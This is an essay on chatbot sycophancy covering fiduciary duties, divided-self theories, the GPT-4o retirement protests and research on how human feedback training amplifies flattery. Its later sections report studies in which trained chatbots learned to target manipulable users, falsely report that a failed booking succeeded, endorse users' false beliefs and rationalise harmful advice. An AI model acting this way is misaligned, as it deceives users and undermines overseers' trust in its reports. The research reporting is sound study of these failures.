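Doctors, lawyers and trustees also know more than the people they serve, so the law imposes a *fiduciary duty* on them, an obligation to put the client's interests before their own. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, proposed something similar for digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They considered a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize conflicts of interest, clearly disclose any that remain and give priority to the user. They thought disclosure alone would fail, because companies would bury the notices in unread terms or show them so often that everyone ignored them. They also doubted that competition would produce loyal assistants, since consumers have often preferred speed, convenience or a low price to things like privacy.

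They recommended that companies make money from people using an assistant rather than from what it does, for example by selling it as a subscription or bundling it with a phone. This would address their typical case, an assistant that recommends whichever product pays its maker. It works less well against sycophancy, because flattery increases use.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, defines alignment as a relationship among the AI system, the user, the developer and society. It counts a system as misaligned if it favours one of them too much at another's expense, so a chatbot that does exactly what its developer intended can still be misaligned. Developers often describe alignment as making a model behave as they intend, a definition that excludes this case.

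In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) turns the idea into specific duties for companies whose assistants people use over a long period. He thinks a company takes on these duties when it designs a system that presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance, even if the company denies this in its terms of service. The duties fall on whoever exercises control, so in the case of the toy rabbit, the developer would answer for what it trained the model to do, and the seller for whatever it monitors or can change.

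Lange sorts the measures companies use by the kind of fault they involve. Training on signals that track users' benefit is not a conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are an imperfect guide to that benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead and doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Using measures tied to retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start. By this scheme, using the thumbs signal in the April 2025 update was at first a matter of competence, while a launch decision based on return rates would have been a conflict of interest.

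He also holds that a breach doesn't require harm. A trustee who puts a client's money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the client gains, because the client was entitled to a judgement free of her own interest. On this view, a regulator can act before anyone is hurt and without having to prove what the company intended. The view also makes the charge much broader, since a company could breach its duty even if its chatbot never flattered anyone.

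Fiduciary law requires a person in such a conflict to eliminate it if possible, or otherwise keep it from influencing decisions. If neither is possible, the person must stop the activity. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the model, with independent reviews and records of the reasons for each decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports the separation, because they found that a firm should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. But the teams that shape the model need the power to stop a launch. OpenAI had a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone in April 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company gave the metrics more weight than the team's doubts.

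Legal scholars disputed an earlier, broader proposal to make digital platforms in general "information fiduciaries". Lange summarizes the objections of Khan and Pozen, who argued that the platforms' conflicts of interest are built into their business, that courts could not enforce the duty at such a scale, and that the label might crowd out stronger measures. In response, he limits his version to assistants that people come to rely on and proposes it alongside regulation. This narrows the first objection but does not remove it, because a companion app that depends on subscriptions also has the conflict built into its business.

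Deciding what loyalty requires is also difficult. Aguirre and colleagues distinguished clear disloyalty, such as a kickback, from cases in which the user's interests are under-specified. They also asked what a loyal system should do when one person's interests conflict with each other. By her parents' account, Bowen Wan's interests conflicted in this way over her epilepsy medication.

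## The view that the conflict lies within the user

Even a loyal chatbot has a problem if its user wants incompatible things. Suppose a man pastes in the first chapter of his novel at midnight and gives a thumbs-up to a reply that calls it extraordinary. If the chatbot is simply failing him, the thumbs-up is misleading evidence of what he wants. If the conflict lies within him, the thumbs-up is accurate, because he does want praise at midnight, although in the morning, when he has to decide whether to send the book to agents, he wants to know what is wrong with it. Better measurement would give a more precise record of both wishes, but someone would still have to choose between them.

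### Wanting not to want something

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, supplied the usual philosophical vocabulary. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving to understand it, but does not want to take the drug.

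He then compared several addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but doesn't want to act on his craving. According to Pomona College's course notes on the article, he can truthfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him. The *wanton* addict takes the drug and has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. He couldn't get rid of it if he tried, but Frankfurt held that he still takes the drug of his own free will.

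Chatbot users may differ in the same way. One woman wishes she didn't go back every night to hear that she was right about her sister. Another has never thought about it. A third knows that the chatbot flatters her and likes it. Only the first has a conflict within her. An operator that claims to serve the second woman's reflective wishes is predicting an opinion she hasn't formed. Probably few people have a settled view on how often a chatbot should disagree with them.

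### A planner and a series of doers

Economists have described the conflict as one between the present and the future. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) models a person as an organization with one *planner* and a separate *doer* for each period. The working paper that preceded it, which has the same title (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978), uses saving as its example. Each doer controls spending in his own period and cares only about that period, so the first doer, if unrestrained, would borrow against a lifetime's income and spend it all. The planner cares about the whole life but does not do the spending.

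The planner has two ways to influence the doers. He can impose a rule that limits their options, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Or he can change what the doers enjoy, for example through guilt, but guilt also makes the spending he allows less enjoyable. This explains why people pay to have fewer choices. Christmas clubs, savings accounts that for years paid no interest, were popular because they made it harder to spend the money.

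Shefrin and Thaler compared the planner to the owner of a bank. An owner who makes the loans himself will interview applicants if interviews improve his decisions enough to cover their cost. If he hires a loan officer who might be lazy or dishonest, he may do better to rely on a mechanical credit score than on the officer's judgment. He can also compromise, for example by letting the officer decide only borderline cases or by barring loans to the officer's friends and relatives.

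The novelist could choose settings that allow the chatbot unlimited warmth about birthday poems but require it to give him the case against quitting his job or breaking off contact with his brother before he does either. He could also ask for a weekly count of the hours he spends using it, since Shefrin and Thaler observed that simply keeping track often helps people cut down.

They argued that such restrictions make sense only in some cases. A man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time, and who knows his taste will change, has no reason to buy fish when he shops at three unless he thinks the earlier preference is in some sense "right". But a man who always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen has good reason to phone in his order at three, because he recognizes his own bias.

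Bowen Wan's situation, as her parents describe it, is closer to the choice between fish and meat, with far more at stake. Avoiding seizures and doing well in interviews were both plans for her future, so siding with the planner can't settle the conflict. Having an accurate account of the risks would have mattered more.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, applied the idea of a divided self to online platforms. They describe a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which measures happiness by how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

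In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as videos, and has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. If an item hooks the impulsive side, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the deliberate side while she still wants more.
- **W** is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
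- **q**, the *span*, is the chance after each item that the deliberate side still wants more.
- **p**, the *moreishness*, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.

The part of the visit that she wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. After that she stays only while she is hooked, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Her average session length T and her welfare U are therefore

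T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If U would be negative, the deliberate side anticipates this and she stays away altogether. With invented values of v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the platform can change only how moreish its content is:

| Moreishness (p) | Session length (T) | Welfare (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

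To the platform, each increase in moreishness looks like progress until she suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare, as at 0.8 here. But longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.8, sessions again last five items, and her welfare is 10 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length.

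In general, they show that if the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value. An example of the second case is a string of instructional videos where one short one would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximizes engagement will come close to maximizing welfare. Moreishness is not always bad. A tutor's jokes may keep a pupil listening and also make the lesson better, up to a point.

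The model was built for feeds, but a chatbot user has to type something before the next reply. That gives the user's deliberate side a chance to stop, though a reply that ends with an offer to do more makes it easier to carry on. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the April 2025 version too eager to keep conversations going. In the model, the user also quits in time only if she can estimate what her visits are worth, and flattery makes that estimate less reliable.

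### Are two selves two principals?

Thaler and Shefrin model a person as an organization in which a planner, who cares about the long run, is the principal, and the doers, who care only about the present, are his unreliable agents. In this model, a chatbot company deals with whichever part of the user is present at the time, and at midnight that is a doer.

There is still a case for treating the planner and the doer as two parties. They give instructions at different times, and the instructions conflict. The doer also has more influence over training, because he gives the thumbs-up ratings while the planner is rarely asked for an opinion. This resembles the common-agency problem.

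Two principals can normally bargain, compensate each other or go to different agents, but the two sides of one person can't, because they share the same money, memory and future. A chatbot that treated them as rivals with equal claims might give the novelist a half-flattering review, which would be little use to him at midnight or in the morning. And if he is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he already sides against his own desire for flattery.

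It is more useful to treat the user as one principal whose instructions conflict, and to ask which instruction should prevail. Ordinary software follows the latest one. A self-binding setting gives the earlier instruction priority on matters the user has chosen in advance. A *cooling-off period* delays a new instruction, so that a midnight request to remove all criticism from reviews of his writing takes effect the next evening unless he cancels it. A *delayed rating* asks him to rate a review a week later, when he has had other readers' opinions.

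### Who decides which preference is reflective?

All of these remedies favour the deliberate side. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Under this assumption, the inner conflict becomes a measurement problem again, with a right answer. Without the assumption, someone has to decide which preference is the reflective one, and critics call this *paternalism* (overriding a person's choice for their own good).

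The considered preference isn't always the better one. The Pomona notes ask whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants, and why one should stop at the second order. A man brought up to think that needing comfort is weak may have a considered preference not to want reassurance, even though reassurance may do him good. He may also have a third-order wish to be less hard on himself.

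The operator is also a poor judge of what users want, because it gains from either answer. If it decides that they really want what they choose at midnight, they stay online. It can also decide that their attachment is unhealthy, withdraw a product that has brought it lawsuits, and present this as care. When users object, it can reply that they wouldn't if they were thinking clearly, and nothing they say could then prove it wrong.

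A ban also restricts people who have no inner conflict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff argued in 2020 over whether to let Replika use the company's technology. Krueger and some others thought it risky, while their opponents said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

### The users who wanted GPT‑4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT‑5, a less validating model, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT‑4o for most users. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, it restored GPT‑4o within days as an option for paying users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that in September the company began switching some sensitive conversations to other models, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

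Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT‑4o, 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote that their companion, Rui, could not exist on another model. Another had built a creative business around GPT‑4o and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Some users made the paternalism objection themselves. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model.

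Some researchers see the #keep4o protest as a symptom of users' emotional attachment to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. It also suggests that research on companion apps supports reading the protest as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The #keep4o community complained in a press release that its opponents were using "a narrative of mental illness" to avoid accountability.

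Lai's figures suggest that grief was only part of the reaction. Among posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Posts that complained about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. However, only 31 posts used coercive terms, and the whole sample came from 381 accounts.

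Duchesne and Xu, two members of the movement, came closer to asking users for their considered views. Their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (2025) collected 645 usable responses in December, four months after the first removal. Of 362 users with a disability or health condition, 65% called GPT‑4o a significant or essential aid. Among those who had looked for a replacement, about 95% said that no other model was adequate. Duchesne and Xu recruited through the hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT, so people who had come to regret their use were unlikely to take part. The survey shows that hundreds of people still wanted GPT‑4o after months to think about it, but it can't show how common such views are or whether the respondents were right about the benefits.

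Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users went further and tried to recreate the model before it disappeared. Building a substitute takes planning, so it is hard to blame on an impulsive doer, although addicts can plan too.

The protesters therefore fit the inner-conflict view badly. They look more like Frankfurt's willing addict, or like people who preferred one product to another. The themes Lai describes don't include people who wished they wanted GPT‑4o less, though such people would have had little reason to post under #Keep4o. The conflict in the posts is between what users said they wanted and what OpenAI decided to offer.

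OpenAI had its own reasons to retire GPT‑4o. Small (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that several wrongful-death lawsuits named it. If that share was of all ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it would be about 800,000 people. Earlier, OpenAI's interests had favored friendlier models. In October 2025, it offered users a choice of friendlier personalities while trying to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Neither decision was wrong just because it suited OpenAI, but users had reason to doubt that the company was deciding purely on their behalf.

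### Asking later, binding in advance and stepping in

One reply to the paternalism objection is to ask users later and let them settle the matter. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of surveys to interpret a much larger body of usage data. In their model, if satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, moreishness is probably too high. A platform can also ask people how much time they meant to spend and compare it with how much they did. It shouldn't simply minimize the difference, because someone who never visits has no overuse to regret.

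A chatbot company could show users a conversation from last month and ask whether the advice had been any good. The survey would miss people who had died or left in disgust. If the company asks the #Keep4o users later and they still want GPT‑4o, it can't claim that they would support its retirement on reflection. It would have to defend the retirement on other grounds, such as the danger to other people who use the same model.

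Another reply is to let users set the rule in advance, so that they decide which of their preferences counts. Ulysses himself ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, but users had not chosen in advance to have OpenAI switch their emotional conversations to another model. If ChatGPT had asked people on a calm day whether to move them to a more cautious model when they were distressed, and they had agreed, the switch would have been self-binding.

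Such rules have weaknesses. Shefrin and Thaler noted that people can get around almost any external rule with some effort, and a user who finds ChatGPT too strict tonight can open another chatbot. They also thought legitimate exceptions were hard to define in advance. The operator still decides which rules to offer and sets the defaults, which many people never change. But the number of users who adopt such rules can be informative. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more and more users add break reminders as a platform optimizes for engagement, the extra engagement is probably coming at their expense.

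Acute crisis calls for a different approach. John Stuart Mill argued that an officer may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Someone who is suicidal or psychotic may be temporarily unable to form a reflective preference, and the harm may be irreversible. A short intervention preserves the person's chance to judge it afterwards. Children need longer-lasting protection because their reflective judgement is still forming.

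The exception is hard to keep narrow. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If attachment counts as a crisis, the exception covers up to three times as many people, including many who would say they are content. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said the September switching covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which is broader still. Of the 421 current GPT‑4o users whom Duchesne and Xu asked about it, 92% said the system had switched them when they shared personal experiences or feelings, and 71% said it had happened during creative writing. These are reports from angry users, but a company that invokes an emergency should be able to show that there was one.

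## How the three views could be told apart

Reading a chatbot's replies cannot settle which of the three views is right, because a flattering reply reads the same whatever caused it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about ChatGPT, found users explaining the same flattery in different ways. Some called it a by-product of training on human ratings. Some thought OpenAI had chosen it to keep people using the product. Others blamed users, saying the chatbot mirrors people's tone and many people like affirmation. These explanations roughly match the three views.

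### One reply, three explanations

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should lend his savings to a friend who is opening a bar. The chatbot can give a candid reply or a flattering one.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (share of users who like it) | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that the user returns tomorrow | 50% | 55% |
| Reflective value to the user | 10 | 4 |

A well-meaning operator that trains on approval picks the flattering reply, because 80% is more than 60%. It never sees the last row.

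Even an operator that sees the last row may pick the flattering reply if it also values usage. Suppose it treats each percentage point of return as worth w points of reflective value. The candid reply then scores 10 + 50w and the flattering one 4 + 55w, so the operator prefers the flattering reply when w is above 1.2. At w = 2, for example, the flattering reply scores 114 and the candid one 110.

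The man probably picks the flattering reply too if he chooses on the spot, but a week later he might wish he had read the other one.

To separate these explanations, we have to change the circumstances and see whether the flattery survives. We can ask what happens when no one profits from usage, what the operator does once it knows the harm, and what the user would choose at another time. If only one cause were at work, the answers would be:

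| Only cause | No one profits from usage | The operator knows the harm | The user chooses on a calm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad measurement | Flattery persists | The operator removes it, even if usage falls | Candour |
| The operator's interest | Flattery stops | Flattery persists | Candour |
| Conflict within the user | Flattery persists | The operator must decide which of the user's wishes to follow | Candour, though he still wants flattery at midnight |

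The last column is the same for all three views, except for the midnight wish. It mainly helps check whether there was a failure at all, since a man who still prefers flattery on a calm day may just like it.

### If no one profits from usage

The best evidence would come from training the same base model twice, with and without signals drawn from usage, and comparing how much each version flatters users. Chatbots run by charities or universities are weaker evidence. A charity's chatbot built on a commercial model inherits whatever flattery the developer trained into it, and the charity may have funders to impress, as the debt-advice charity does.

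In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness can still make them worse off. This shows that such harm is possible without a profit motive, but not that it is common.

If chatbots run without a profit motive also flatter users, a commercial motive isn't necessary to produce flattery. Preference models that reward agreement with a user's mistakes already point that way. But a particular company could still have encouraged flattery for profit, so its financial incentives may be worth investigating. The finding also wouldn't distinguish bad measurement from a conflict within the user, since people using a charity's chatbot can also like praise in the moment that they wouldn't want on reflection.

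If removing the usage signals eliminates the flattery, they were contributing to it. If the flattery only decreases, the size of the drop is a rough estimate of how much they added. The operator might still have added the signals in good faith, believing that people return to a chatbot because it helps them.

### If the operator knows the harm

An operator that cares only about the user switches to the candid reply once it learns what is in the last row of the table, and accepts that fewer people will come back, while an operator with w = 2 doesn't switch. Internal documents are the main evidence of which kind of operator a company is. They can show what staff knew and when, what experiments found about usage, and whether anyone shelved a working fix because it lowered return rates.

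We can learn more from how a company treats mild flattery than from how it treats dangerous flattery. The operator's threshold is the user's loss divided by the gain in returns, which is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 in the example. If the flattering reply were worth 9 to the user instead of 4, the threshold would be 0.2. An operator with w = 1 would therefore remove the seriously harmful flattery and keep the mild kind. A company that acts on a dangerous fault has shown only that it doesn't value usage above everything. However, mild flattery rarely reaches a court.

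The fix also has to leave the operator worse off in some way. Suppose users complain so loudly about the flattering reply that its return rate falls from 55% to 49%. The reply then scores 4 + 49w, which is below 10 + 50w for any operator that values usage at all. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update amid public ridicule is therefore weak evidence about its motives.

Candour may not reduce usage even in normal times. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give away, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. If that were true everywhere, a company that tracked return rates would have a commercial reason to reduce flattery.

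But their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, so the experiment compared two levels of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level of validation that users like best. An operator that maximized return rates would aim for that level, and so would a well-meaning one that trained on approval. Their tasks were also mostly impersonal. In the experiment by Cheng and her colleagues, people discussed real conflicts from their own lives and preferred the affirming chatbot.

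If flattery persists after the operator knows about it, the operator may be protecting its usage, but it may also have tried and failed to fix the problem, or decided to respect users who want a warm chatbot. If an operator removes flattery and accepts lower usage, that is good evidence that it put the user's interest first in that decision, though not that it did so in earlier ones.

### If the user chooses at another time

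*RLHS* (2025) proposes a way to use later judgement in training. A real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product. A model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the buyer's needs, and the user rates the advice after seeing it. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In the example, the man would rate the reply after finding out whether his friend repaid him. The operator would need many such cases, because a sensible loan can go wrong through bad luck.

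Later regret is useful evidence when it appears. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. For distorted beliefs, they made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many soon regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me".

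In another group of about 50, users came to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held these beliefs. A company that surveyed both groups would record a failure in the first and satisfied customers in the second, although the second may have suffered more. Kirk and colleagues saw this problem with asking users later. Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation. They acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. If so, some of these users got what they wanted.

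Choices made in advance are harder for a flattering chatbot to influence. About 8% of the discussions in the Reddit study concerned custom instructions or prompts to reduce sycophancy, and one user had set ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. In about 10%, users expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour. People who discuss ChatGPT on Reddit aren't typical users, but these differences suggest that no single default would match everyone's considered preference.

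Users' behaviour can provide evidence without a survey. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a platform inserts a break, people who still want more will carry on, while people who were staying out of impulse tend to leave. A chatbot company could pause some long conversations at random and count how many users resume. It could also check whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit, which would suggest that the long sessions are making users worse off.

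To distinguish a badly informed user from one with conflicting desires, we also have to tell the user at the time that the reply is flattering. ChatGPT's praise convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed, and the user lost all motivation on learning that the praise was sycophantic. That person lacked information that a candid reply would have supplied. But someone who knows the praise is empty, asks for it anyway and regrets it the next morning has conflicting desires.

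Some users show doubt during the conversation. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize language models for people's well-being, describes reports of "delusional spirals" in which users said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing while the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Among other things, those users wanted reassurance at the time that they could trust their grip on reality. Their doubts were enough to show that a more ordinary explanation was worth offering, and the chatbot didn't need to predict their later views.

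### When the model breaks the operator's own rules

The April 2025 update also broke OpenAI's own rule against sycophancy, which other parts of its *Model Spec* (2025) supported. The version dated 11 April compared the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request runs counter to the user's best interests but then respects the user's decision. It also ruled out white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model must not assure him that she will.

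So the update went against OpenAI's stated wishes and also failed its users. If the operator counts as a principal, the model failed both principals, which doesn't fit the simple picture of a chatbot obeying the company at the user's expense. OpenAI has argued that a clear public target for model behaviour helps people tell bugs from features, and the flattery was a bug by that standard.

But a published rule shows only what a company asked for. We have to look at what the company launches to see how much it values usage. A company can sincerely write a rule against flattery and still approve updates using measures that reward flattery. Its instructions may also conflict with each other. One Reddit user quoted what they said was an earlier GPT‑4o system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model), which told the model to match the user's "vibe". The April 2025 Model Spec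 gave OpenAI's system messages more authority than the rule against sycophancy. If the quotation is genuine, the model had a higher-ranking instruction that could push it towards flattery, although matching someone's tone doesn't require agreeing with them.

### Causes that work together

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes how the causes can reinforce each other. Users trust a sycophantic chatbot more, so they may turn to it more often. Developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, because it drives engagement. Users' positive feedback goes into training and makes the next model more sycophantic. The user's own inclinations, the operator's interest and a faulty measure thus all contribute to the same flattering reply.

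A commercial motive can also explain why a bad measure stays in place. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the flattering reply in the example is worth 4 to the user or a harmless 10, and could pay for a study to find out. With w = 2, the flattering reply scores 114 or 120, against 110 for the candid one. The operator would release it in both cases, so the study isn't worth buying. With w = 0.5, the flattering reply scores 31.5 or 37.5, against 35, so the decision depends on the answer and the study may be worth its cost.

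The operator with w = 2 will look innocent from outside. It trains on approval, nobody there has chosen to harm anyone, and its staff can truthfully say they had no evidence of harm. To catch this case, we also need to ask what the operator could easily have found out, not just what it did once it knew. Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as the problem becomes better known. *Position* calls sycophancy a "predictable failure mode" of training on labels that reward affirmation, since affirming replies tend to score well in short tests.

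The conflict within the user matters here too, because the operator can profit from it. If the man never wanted flattery at midnight, it wouldn't bring him back. Kleinberg and colleagues make a related point about their own model. They think even people who mainly blame profit need an account of users' inconsistent choices, because those choices interact with the profit motive in complicated ways, and because regulators need that account to decide which practices to restrict.

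When causes combine like this, the order of the remedies matters. The operator with w = 2 would release the flattering reply even if it had a better measure. If it valued return visits less, say because it gave up advertising and w fell to 0.5, it would have a reason to pay for the study and act on the result.

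## Whether flattery appears without a commercial motive

If bad measurement can produce flattery on its own, models that nobody trained to raise usage should flatter people too. Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training with the signals from its customers removed. But they can study raters who gain nothing from a chatbot's success, and they can train smaller models or examine how those models work internally.

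### What paid raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. These chatbots are long out of date, but later work still starts from the researchers' findings about the cause.

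"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) first examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness training data, in which a person had marked the better reply of each pair. GPT‑4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict the human choice. On pairs it hadn't seen, the model was right 71% of the time, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply people chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies, which the developer did want.

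Sharma and colleagues next tested 266 misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. Crowd workers shown the replies also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the replies weren't flattering them, and they had no way to look things up. They probably erred because they couldn't tell a good argument for a falsehood from one for the truth. Their errors came from poor measurement, not from a motive to increase usage. However, the researchers made the test deliberately hard by picking each persuasive falsehood from 4,096 attempts, and everyday flattery is less polished.

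Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on Claude 2's sycophancy. Two forms increased, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. The preference model selected more truthful replies when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. The existing ratings therefore held more information about truth than Anthropic had been using, which supports the objection that somebody chooses a faulty measure.

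### How training enlarges a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when an advantage for agreement as small as six points matters. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer trains. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

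Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model endorses it in a share p of its replies before training. If every endorsement earns reward a and every correction earns c, the share after training is

p′ = p·e^(βa) / (p·e^(βa) + (1 − p)·e^(βc))

With invented values of p = 40%, a = 1 and c = 0, the share of endorsements rises to 64% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 2. Swapping the two rewards lowers the share to 20% at β = 1. With the original rewards and β = 1, a model that endorses the belief only 1% of the time rises to about 3%, because training has few endorsements to amplify.

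Comparing average rewards can mislead a developer. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine endorsements in ten earn 0 and the tenth, which is brilliantly written, earns 4. Corrections then earn more on average (1 against 0.4), and light training at β = 0.1 lowers the share of endorsements from 40% to 39%. Stronger training at β = 1 raises the share to 61%, because the few very high scores have much more influence. A developer who saw sycophancy fall in a lightly trained version could therefore end up with a final version that is more sycophantic than the original.

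Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the people who supply the comparisons. If these people tend to prefer replies that affirm the user's position, the learned reward will too. The calculation does not include usage or revenue. In their experiments, such differences in reward were common, and training on them shifted the models' behaviour in every setup.

They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on agreement. To apply it, a developer needs to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and that is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a quarrel between sisters.

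### Training on simulated thumbs

Unlike paid raters, who judge other people's conversations, a user who presses thumbs-up is rating a reply about his own plans and feelings. OpenAI added this kind of signal in April 2025. To test the effect of such ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small Meta model that had already had safety training and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

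In one setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. The model behaved almost faultlessly at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them, and later it advised them on how to do it.

Not everyone would reward that, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Most simulated users were independent-minded and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their backgrounds and encouraged harm with them while treating everyone else properly. This makes the problem easy to miss. If 2% of conversations go wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of them.

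Williams and colleagues tried two standard remedies, with disappointing results. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful replies but improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but not when the chatbot had to book travel and the booking tool failed. The model trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and rated it well. With the filter, it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

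When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. A company reading this reasoning might find no mention of keeping customers.

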